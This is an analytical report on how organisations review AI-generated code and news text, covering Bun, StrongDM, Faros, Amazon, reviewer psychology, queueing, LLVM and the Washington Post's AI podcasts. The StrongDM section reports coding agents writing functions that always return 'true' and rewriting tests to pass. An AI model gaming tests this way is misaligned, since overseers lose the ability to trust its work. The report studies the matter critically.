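Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Sumner says that it starts slightly faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. He also noted that, as of 19 July, the Rust version had not reached a regular release of Bun and was available separately only through the channel for early testers. Claude Code's users were therefore running it before most people who install Bun directly.

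### StrongDM's ban on human review

The Bun port had a working predecessor to test against, but most new software doesn't. At StrongDM, a security software company, one team has agents build new software and forbids people to read the code. McCarthy (2026) says in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that people may not write it either. Justin McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team in July 2025 with two colleagues. According to StrongDM's *Factory*, the team's site about the project, people still specify what the software should do and correct the system that produces it.

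The team made little progress until it added tests, which soon proved inadequate. If a test expects the answer "true", a function that always returns "true" will pass it, and the agents wrote code like that. They could also rewrite tests kept with the code to match whatever the code did. The team therefore began using what it calls scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase.

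A model judges the results, because much of the team's software contains AI components and has no single correct output. The team now estimates the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user, which it calls "satisfaction", instead of checking only whether every test passed. It built imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Docs and several other services so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading or damaging the live ones.

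A satisfaction score depends on the accuracy of the grader. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail. A grader that catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 10 percent of successes would flag 135 runs and report 86.5 percent satisfaction, when the true figure is 95 percent. A lenient grader that catches 30 percent of failures and flags no successes would report 98.5 percent. An organisation that chose the grader with the higher score would pick the lenient one. The imitation services can also make the score wrong. If the copy of Slack handles a lost connection differently from the real Slack, every scenario that relies on it could give the wrong result.

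McCarthy's post explains how the team works, but it reports no defect or incident rates, so it doesn't establish that the software is reliable. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the two rules invert how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for this. StrongDM could still have a named person sign off on each release. But that person would be vouching for the scenarios, the grader and the imitation services, and the signature would mean little unless they had examined all of them.

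### Incidents at companies that adopted AI tools

Some of the most alarming figures on AI-assisted code come from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*. Faros, which sells a platform that measures the work of engineering teams, analysed about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI tool use with its two quarters of highest use.

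Incidents per pull request, meaning failures in live systems, rose by 242.7 percent. A pull request here is any proposed code change, including one by an employee. Pull requests merged without human or AI review rose by 31.3 percent. The median time a pull request spent in review rose by more than 440 percent.

Faros's figure for incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Incidents per pull request grew to 3.43 times their old level, but monthly incidents rose by only 57.9 percent, to 1.58 times their old level. Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests fell to 1.58 / 3.43, or 46 percent, of its old level, yet Faros also reports that each developer merged 16 percent more of them. The figures may come from different groups of teams, or a few teams with very large increases may have pulled up the average. Either way, a company should not expect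 its own incidents to triple, although one passage of the report suggests that it should.

The bug figures are more consistent with each other. Bugs rose by 54 percent per developer and 28.7 percent per pull request, which implies about 20 percent more pull requests per developer, close to the 16 percent that Faros measured. A 28.7 percent rise is still bad, but it is much smaller than 242.7 percent.

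The 31.3 percent is the growth in unreviewed merges, not their share of the total, and Faros does not report the level they started from. An increase of that size could take the unreviewed share from 5 percent of pull requests to between 6 and 7 percent, or from 40 percent to more than half. Part of the increase could also reflect the larger number of pull requests, if Faros counted unreviewed merges rather than calculating their share.

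None of this shows that AI tools caused the harm. Teams generally used AI more over time, so Faros is largely comparing earlier quarters with later ones, and anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The average pull request also grew by 51 percent, and a larger change has more room for bugs. Faros says it has yet to examine whether size explains the rise in bugs and incidents. Its data can't establish its conclusion that the problem lies in how companies write code rather than in how they review it.

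AI agents opened fewer than 1 percent of the pull requests, so the study mostly concerns developers who write code with AI tools and submit it themselves, and it is weak evidence about arrangements like StrongDM's. Faros recommends that every change pass some kind of check, with people reading the high-risk changes and AI reviewers handling some of the rest. In its data, AI already reviews a quarter of all pull requests.

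### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. The Financial Times then reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) says the newspaper had seen internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the causes.

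Amazon disputes this. It says only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems allowed the mistake to do more damage than it should have. The company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It similarly blamed a December disruption to its cloud business on a user's error in configuring access controls, according to GeekWire.

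Some evidence supports the newspaper's account. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" had been removed from the later one. CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. But a line in a draft is not the result of an investigation, and Amazon may have removed the reference because it was wrong.

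Amazon apparently tightened its checks. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If these requirements apply whether or not an engineer used AI, Amazon could introduce them and still truthfully deny having a new rule for AI users. Even so, the conflict over Treadwell's reported instruction about junior and mid-level engineers would remain unresolved in the public record.

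By Amazon's account, testing AI-written code would not have prevented the AI-related incident, because no such code was involved. The AI gave advice, which affected the live system when an engineer acted on it. Checking that advice against the wiki would not have caught the error because the wiki was out of date, just as the help-page script misses a wrong refund deadline when the database contains the old one. A senior engineer's sign-off would have helped only if that engineer knew the wiki was out of date or checked whether it was.

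### Tests or a reader's approval

Some developers argue that passing tests are better evidence than a reader's approval. Anyone can rerun a reliable test and get the same result, and the same test will also check later changes. An approval may record only that a colleague clicked a button. At 500 lines an hour, one person would also need about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to read the million lines that the Bun port added. The test suite takes far less time and can run after every correction.

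The usual reply is that tests check only what someone thought to specify. All 19 of Bun's known regressions got past a test suite that makes more than a million comparisons. A careful reader might well have asked about a number that a code comment described as a placeholder. Readers can also judge things that are hard to test, such as whether the company should build the feature.

How much a passing test shows depends on where the test came from. Bun's developers had built up their tests before the port, against a program that people were already using, so the tests did not reflect the translator's misunderstandings. Suppose a shop asks a model to write both the code and the tests for a 20 percent discount on orders over $100. If the model takes "over $100" to include exactly $100, the code will charge $80 for a $100 order and the test will check for $80. The test will pass, but this shows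 only that the model interpreted the rule consistently.

An organisation can measure part of what its tests miss by planting bugs. An engineer might make 200 small changes to a working program, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", and count how many make a test fail. If 170 do, the tests catch 85 percent of bugs of that kind. The engineer could also send the same bugs to human reviewers and compare the results, including the time each method took. But planted bugs are changes to existing code, so they are a poor guide to whether tests or reviewers would notice missing code, such as a checkout with no code for refunding a discounted order.

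A port like Bun's should do what the old program did, and a large test suite already exists to check this. Passing all of those tests is better evidence that the port works than approval from someone who has skimmed a million lines of code. For a new feature, the tests need checking too. A reviewer with only an hour may do better to read the tests than the code, because a test with a wrong expectation will let the same error through every time it runs.

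## What human reviewers catch, and how fast the queue grows

In the example of 10,000 items, the classifier flags 1,350, of which 400 are defective, and misses another 100 defective items. Suppose people read only the flagged items, stop 75 percent of the defective ones and approve everything else. They stop 300 defective items and let 100 through. Including the 100 that the classifier missed, 200 of the 9,700 released items are defective, or 2.1 percent, compared with 5 percent with no checks.

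Even with perfect reviewers, 100 errors would still escape, because reviewers never see what the classifier passed. The 75 percent detection rate is also invented, and a real one can be much lower when errors are rare or when the reviewer starts from a machine's confident answer.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Specialists also miss more when targets are rare. A trade report, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, describes a study in which participants missed 30 percent of cancers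 in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but 12 percent of the same cancers in a session where it was common.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People might get worse at telling targets from everything else, or they might want more evidence before reporting one. Rarity had no consistent effect on people's ability to tell the difference, but it made them much more inclined to answer that no target was there. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts toward that answer, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

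A change of threshold alone can make a reviewer miss many more defects. Suppose that a reviewer's suspicion of each item is a number, and that these numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for sound items and 2 for defective ones. A reviewer who stops everything above 1 misses 16 percent of defective items and stops 16 percent of sound ones. If the reviewer gets used to clean work and raises the threshold to 1.5, the share of sound items stopped falls to 7 percent, but the share of defective items missed rises to 31 percent.

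These results may not carry over to text and code, since following an argument is different from scanning an image. If they do, a better model will make its reviewers less reliable, though fewer defects can still get through overall. If reviewers read all 10,000 items, and a better model cut the number of defects from 500 to 50 while the miss rate doubled from 25 to 50 percent, they would miss 25 defects instead of 125. But an organisation that still assumed a 75 percent detection rate would expect them to miss only about 12.

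Automated checks can help here by concentrating the errors. Defects make up 30 percent of the items the classifier flags, so the people reviewing them have good reason to stay suspicious. Among the 8,650 items it passed, about one in 87 has a defect.

Reviewers also seem more likely to miss rare kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, an editor who corrects prices all day may well overlook the one help page that tells customers to mix two dangerous cleaning products.

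### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's answer and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. An editor makes a commission error by accepting a model's wrong refund deadline, and an omission error by leaving a wrong price uncorrected because the script didn't flag it.

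*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent for moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

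If these figures applied to a release gate, even the best reviewers would catch fewer than half of the machine's errors. But the researchers simulated the AI product, and it had a high error rate, 30 percent on those 40 mammograms. Readers might defer more to a product that is usually right, or they might be more careful in a real clinic, where a mistake could harm a patient.

A larger simulation, with 223 health professionals, compared AI support with a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong support reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to verify, so human review may be weakest for the outputs that are hardest to check. Giving the reviewer the machine's explanation doesn't reliably help and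 sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. This is a reason to withhold the explanation until the reviewer has formed a view, much as Sumner withheld the translator's reasoning from Bun's AI reviewers.

The fluent writing of large language models could make people more likely to defer to them, but the evidence is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself, so some of those physicians presumably ignored good advice.

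In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors, and a reviewer's value depends on catching the machine's errors.

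### The arithmetic of the queue

Reviewers can also run out of time. If one person can review 50 items a day, the 1,350 flagged items will take 27 days. When new items keep arriving, the delay depends on how close the arrival rate is to the reviewer's capacity.

In the simplest model, items arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate of μ a day, with review times that also vary at random (in the technical sense, both follow exponential distributions). Let P(n) be the share of time that n items are waiting or under review. Over the long run, the number of items rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n, so

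λ × P(n) = μ × P(n + 1)

Each additional item is therefore λ/μ times as likely as the one before. This makes the average number of items λ/(μ − λ), provided that λ is less than μ. Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review, 1/(μ − λ). With a capacity of 50 a day:

| Arrivals per day | Share of time reviewer is busy | Average items waiting or under review | Average time to finish |
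|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 4 | 0.1 day |
| 45 | 90% | 9 | 0.2 day |
| 48 | 96% | 24 | 0.5 day |
| 49 | 98% | 49 | 1 day |
| 60 | 100% | Grows by 10 a day | Keeps growing |

A rise from 40 to 48 arrivals a day, or 20 percent, makes the delay five times as long. The reviewer can't use idle time from a quiet morning on an afternoon rush, and with so little spare capacity each rush takes days to clear. At 60 arrivals a day, the backlog reaches 200 after 20 working days, and a new item then waits four days before its review begins.

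A manager in this position can add reviewers, shorten reviews or let some work through unread. If the reviewer catches 75 percent of defects, releasing one item in six without review lowers the overall detection rate to 62.5 percent. The reviewer could instead read all 60 items by cutting each review from nearly ten minutes to just under eight, which is better if the faster reviews still catch more than 62.5 percent of defects. If the manager can tell which items are least likely to be defective, releasing those unread lets fewer defects through than releasing a random sixth.

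### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that ended up doing all three. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. In April 2026, pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times their early-2025 level.

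| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

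The number of pull requests roughly tripled and the share without human review rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment also grew, by about two thirds, so people were reviewing more than before but covering a smaller share of the code.

The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month. If reviewers had read the additional pull requests with the same care, they would probably have commented on more, although some silent approvals surely followed a careful reading that found no problems.

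The delays followed the pattern of an overloaded queue. Before the increase, nine in ten pull requests that got a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That time limit peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests recovered because more of them bypassed this queue, some through an AI review followed by automatic approval.

He and colleagues can't tell exactly how much of the increase AI caused. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use, and that other company-wide changes account for the rest of the increase. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases.

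*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. About 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI got a formal review from someone other than the author, the same share as before AI agents came into use. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific developers caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, though only to 40 percent in projects that were active throughout.

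Open-source projects can be laxer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than core members, the opposite of what one would expect. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), AI agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents also drew more comments. A study by He and colleagues also found more comments on AI-written changes, but there the reviews lasted about 20 percent longer, after adjusting for the size of the change, its author and the month. The agents' faster merges in the other study may simply reflect narrower tasks.

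These four studies count reviews and comments, but none measures the share of bugs that reviewers catch. A reviewer can leave ten comments on variable names and still miss a bug.

### What a flat revert rate shows

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. At He and colleagues' company, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. That share should have risen if reviewers had begun to let through many changes that immediately broke the product, so the company probably avoided a sudden collapse in quality.

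The revert rate is much less informative about defects that take time to notice. If 5 percent of merged changes are defective, and the team notices 40 percent of the defects and reverts half of those, the revert rate is 1 percent. If the defective share rises to 8 percent but the team notices only a quarter of the defects, perhaps because fewer people now know the code, and still reverts half of those, the revert rate is still 1 percent. Developers may also fix a bug instead of reverting the change, and AI makes fixes easier to write.

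The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer at the company made 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before AI adoption, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They did not have access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

They did check whether developers had to clean up after AI-written changes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase within a week of merging an AI-written change than within a week of merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so most of the difference seems to reflect being busier that week. The test would miss a bug that surfaced after two months or that a colleague fixed. Faros, which counted bugs rather than reverts, did find more bugs per pull request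 when AI use was heavy.

The fall in the merge rate from 91 to 85 percent is also ambiguous. Reviewers may have become stricter, or developers may have abandoned more of their own drafts because drafts had become easy to produce.

### More code, few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before AI use was so widespread. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180 percent more commits, worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases (packaged versions for users).

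Demirer and colleagues argue that human work later in the process, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products, holds back the gains. They express this with an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, gives a sense of what this means. If X is the amount of AI-assisted code and H the human effort applied to it, both measured relative to their starting levels, then output is

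Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by about 24 percent. Even with an unlimited supply of code, it would rise by only 26 percent. A 10 percent increase in human effort would raise that limit to about 39 percent.

The gap between code and releases does not prove that review is the bottleneck. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, but the number of files touched rose to only 3.9 times. That drop-off is much larger than any later one, and it occurs before anyone reviews a pull request. Some of the extra code may be padding, and developers may put more changes into each release. The researchers found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they studied but no increase in total use, which suggests either that many of the extra apps were poor or that users had trouble finding them. Their data exclude software that companies build for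 internal use, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

### Smaller changes, planted errors and breaks

Splitting work into smaller pieces can reduce delays even if the total amount of reading stays the same. Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and gets 40 items, each taking 9.6 minutes to review. On average, an item waits about 19 minutes before its review begins. If nine in ten items take 4.8 minutes and the tenth takes 52.8 minutes, the average review is still 9.6 minutes, but the average wait rises to about an hour because small items get stuck behind large ones. AI tools can make items larger. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But a reviewer who sees only one small piece at a time may miss a conflict between two pieces.

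An organisation can measure its reviewers the way it measures its tests, by planting known errors. If it plants 40 and the reviewers catch 30, the estimated detection rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 86 percent. Someone has to remove the planted errors afterwards, including the ones the reviewers missed. Airports in many countries use a similar system, which inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screeners when they have spotted one.

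Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and gave feedback on them, and false alarms did not rise significantly. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. By analogy, planted spelling mistakes would do little to help an editor notice dangerous advice.

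Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to fix the problem. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double reading.

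Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that the bias towards answering "absent" was larger when people learned the result after every trial, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. An organisation that plants errors might therefore do better to tell reviewers which ones they missed than to tell them each time they correctly pass a clean page.

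The evidence for rotating reviewers or giving them breaks is weaker. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter shifts could help, but explaining why people miss targets doesn't show that breaks prevent the misses.

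### Making the submitter read first

LLVM, an open-source compiler project, tries to limit what enters its review queue. Its policy allows contributors to use AI but requires them to read and review everything it generates before they ask anyone else to. They remain the authors and must be able to answer questions about the work. They should also label contributions that contain substantial AI-generated content. Newcomers should start with changes small enough to understand fully. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval.

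The main rule of LLVM's policy is that a contribution must be worth more to the project than the work of reviewing it. The policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive", because they use up the effort of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Maintainers can label such a pull request and ask the contributor to make it smaller or more useful. If the contributor doesn't, maintainers can have the discussion locked.

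In the queue example, if submitters read their own work first and withdraw a quarter of it, arrivals fall from 60 a day to 45. The backlog then stops growing, and the average delay is 0.2 days. Submitters may also find errors in the work they still submit. But they are as prone to automation bias as any reviewer when a model gives them a plausible answer, and newcomers may not know enough to recognise a mistake.

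LLVM's policy doesn't include figures on whether it has reduced the load. A discussion among LLVM developers that predates the current version, *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, shows what prompted it. One of the most active reviewers of Clang, LLVM's compiler for the C family of languages, wrote that people who relied on AI understood their changes less well and improved more slowly, and that some used AI to answer his questions. As a result, he had less time for everyone, including newcomers who wrote their own code. Another participant said that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had banned AI-generated bug reports because their volume amounted to an attack on the project.

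The reviewer wanted LLVM to ban AI contributions too, although he accepted that a ban would have to rely on contributors' honesty. Others replied that most new developers will start with AI and that reviewers should judge the quality of a change, whatever tools produced it. One participant objected even to disclosure, because contributors have a reason to leave off an AI label if reviewers disregard poor work that carries one.

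## Editorial sign-off in newsrooms

Newspapers required editors to sign off on stories before publication long before they had AI. Typically, a reporter writes a story, and an editor questions its sources and rewrites the weak parts. A standards editor decides hard cases, such as whether to name a suspect, and the paper publishes a correction if an error gets through. The possibility of a public correction also gives editors a reason to read carefully beforehand.

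This chain protects readers only if they get the text the editor approved, and some AI text is added after approval. *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) describes how several publications use AI. The New Yorker has AI voices read its stories aloud, which doesn't change the wording. Business Insider has used an AI tool to generate a few stories, which a person then edited, so the editor's job is much the same as with a reporter's draft. The Wall Street Journal and others use AI to summarise stories that people wrote. It is easy to release a summary without checking it because an editor has already approved the original story. But a model that shortens a court report can drop the word "alleged", and the editor who approved the full report may never see the summary.

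### The Washington Post's podcasts

On 10 December 2025, the Washington Post added "Your Personal Podcast" to its app. Two AI hosts discuss about four news stories in four to eight minutes, and listeners can choose the topics, length and hosts. Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* reports that the project took about six months. In *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (Chappell, 2025), Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, says that one language model turns a Post story into a short script and a second checks the script for accuracy. She does not mention anyone reading the script before listeners hear it.

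Within 48 hours, Post staff had noticed errors. Some were mispronunciations, but others were misattributed or invented quotes, according to *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025). The hosts also added commentary, such as presenting a source's opinion as the paper's own position. The second model had presumably failed to catch any of this.

The Post already knew about the problem. Tani obtained an internal review of three rounds of tests, in which testers marked each script as publishable or not. Between 68 and 84 percent of scripts failed. Some of those were probably fine, because the testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt so that the Post would get the fullest possible list of problems.

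A rough calculation shows how much this caution could matter. Suppose that the testers caught every bad script and also failed half of the good ones. If p is the share of bad scripts, the failure rate is

p + 0.5 × (1 − p)

Even if the testers were this cautious, 36 percent of the scripts were unfit to publish in the best round, where the failure rate was 68 percent. At a failure rate of 84 percent, 68 percent of the scripts were unfit.

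The effect on listeners depends on what the testers counted as a script. If each script was a whole episode, 36 percent of episodes had something wrong. If each script covered one story, and errors in different stories were independent, the chance that all four stories in an episode were sound was 0.64⁴, or about 17 percent. The Post could have improved the scripts between the tests and the release, but it wrote in its own review that further small prompt changes were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes".

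The product review team still recommended release. It said it would work with the newsroom on the remaining problems and label the podcast as a work in progress that could contain errors. Kattleman and the chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, announced the podcast to staff. Tani does not say who made the final decision.

According to the review, "news" classed scripts as publishable or not publishable, which suggests that newsroom staff did some of the testing. If so, people with editorial experience judged most of the scripts unpublishable, and the Post released the podcast anyway. The company learned a lot about quality from the tests but didn't make release depend on passing them.

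Karen Pensiero, the Post's head of standards, told colleagues that the podcast's errors were "frustrating for all of us". *The Post's A.I. 'Disaster'* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff raised the errors in the newsroom's standards channel on Slack, where one person asked what guardrails the podcast had. Some in the newsroom told Tani that a journalist who made the same mistakes could lose their job.

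### "It is currently in Beta"

The Post defended itself by saying that it had not really launched the podcast. A spokesperson said that the Post has users try unfinished digital products in a beta stage and launches them only if customers like them. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the Post intended to keep publishing the podcasts.

This is a reasonable way to develop many kinds of software, because users notice a broken button and can complain, but a listener usually can't tell that a quote is invented. Kattleman also told Digiday that the Post would judge the podcast by measures such as how often people came back to it. A podcast with fluent, invented quotes could do well on that measure. The product team had a separate scoring algorithm that covered factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging the podcast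 was. If the team combined these into one score, a lively script could score well despite its inaccuracies.

The Post was open about the lack of ordinary editing. Its help page said that the feature "is not a traditional editorial podcast", and a note in the app told listeners to "verify information" against the original stories. That is more honest than letting people assume that an editor had checked the script, but it leaves the checking to listeners. A listener who reads the four stories behind an episode to check it no longer needs the podcast. If 10,000 listeners each spent 20 minutes doing this, it would take them about 3,300 hours in total.

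Editors might be able to do the same work much faster. Suppose the Post used 100 stories a day and generated three versions of each, for different hosts and lengths. At ten minutes a script, checking all 300 would take editors 50 hours a day, or just over six full working days. That is a lot of staff time for an experimental product, but the Post could reduce it by offering fewer stories. But if the models wrote a new script for every listener, nobody could check them all in advance, and the podcast would be more like a chatbot.

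Personalised podcasts are also harder to correct. The Washington Post Guild, the union for the paper's staff, pointed out that the Post issues a correction when a story contains an error, and asked why staff should support technology held to a lower standard. The Post can add a correction to a web page for later readers. Few people replay yesterday's news, so to correct a podcast the Post would need to know which listeners had heard the faulty script and send them the correction.

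### Politico's union contract

An internal AI policy works only if management is willing to follow it. At Politico, some of the rules were in a union contract, which gave about 260 journalists a way to enforce them. NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse* reports that an arbitrator found Politico had breached the contract by not giving the union 60 days' notice to bargain over new AI tools and by using new technology to perform tasks without human oversight.

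NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes the two products in dispute. "Live Summaries" covered the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, and Capitol AI Report-Builder was a tool for subscribers to Politico's professional service. Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025) quotes the union's account of the ruling, which says the summaries appeared prominently on the homepage "without human editing, outside the normal content system".

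The second half of that quotation may matter as much as the first. Editors often approve stories in the newsroom's content system, where the publisher can later look up who approved them. If a product team builds another route to the homepage, the summaries can bypass the editors even though nobody decided to remove editorial review.

According to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, the arbitrator wrote that AI was the clear winner "if the goal is speed and the cost is accuracy and accountability". He thought it fell short if accuracy and accountability were the baseline, but only "as used in these instances". The ruling therefore doesn't establish that AI summaries are always worse than a journalist's, or that a publisher couldn't use them with an editor.

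Most of the public account comes from the union, which presents the case as a major victory. In May 2026, Politico agreed to shut down both tools, according to *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools at center of landmark arbitration*. But the union had filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the ruling came in November 2025. Readers of a faulty convention summary would have needed the correction within hours. The contract may deter other publishers from launching similar tools without consulting their journalists, but arbitration is far too slow to serve as a check before publication.

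### What the EU requires

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act applies to "deployers", which are organisations or people that use an AI system under their own authority, such as a newspaper that generates summaries. If they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose the use of AI. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act also has an exception for law enforcement.

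This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in 2026, did not delay it. The Omnibus gave some companies until 2 December to meet a separate duty, under Article 50(2), to mark AI output in a way that computers can detect, but only for AI systems already on the market before 2 August. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) make clear that this extension does not apply to the duty to label text, although the earlier web page for its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the extension loosely enough that a publisher might think it does. A publisher must label even text that it generated before 2 August if it publishes the text after that date without review.

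Public interest is a broad category in the guidelines, covering politics, health, consumer safety and economic news. One example is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. The category excludes fantasy novels and most product descriptions.

The Commission's guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the content's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, including at least fact-checking. The definition used so far doesn't require fact-checking. An editor who reads an AI summary, finds it clear and approves it without checking it against the story would meet that definition but not the Commission's.

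Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, actually exercises the power to approve, change or reject the text for reasons of substance. A written editorial policy alone is not enough, and neither is a spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval. For example, under the guidelines, a site must label its AI-generated articles if a second AI system edits them and a person then checks only the grammar.

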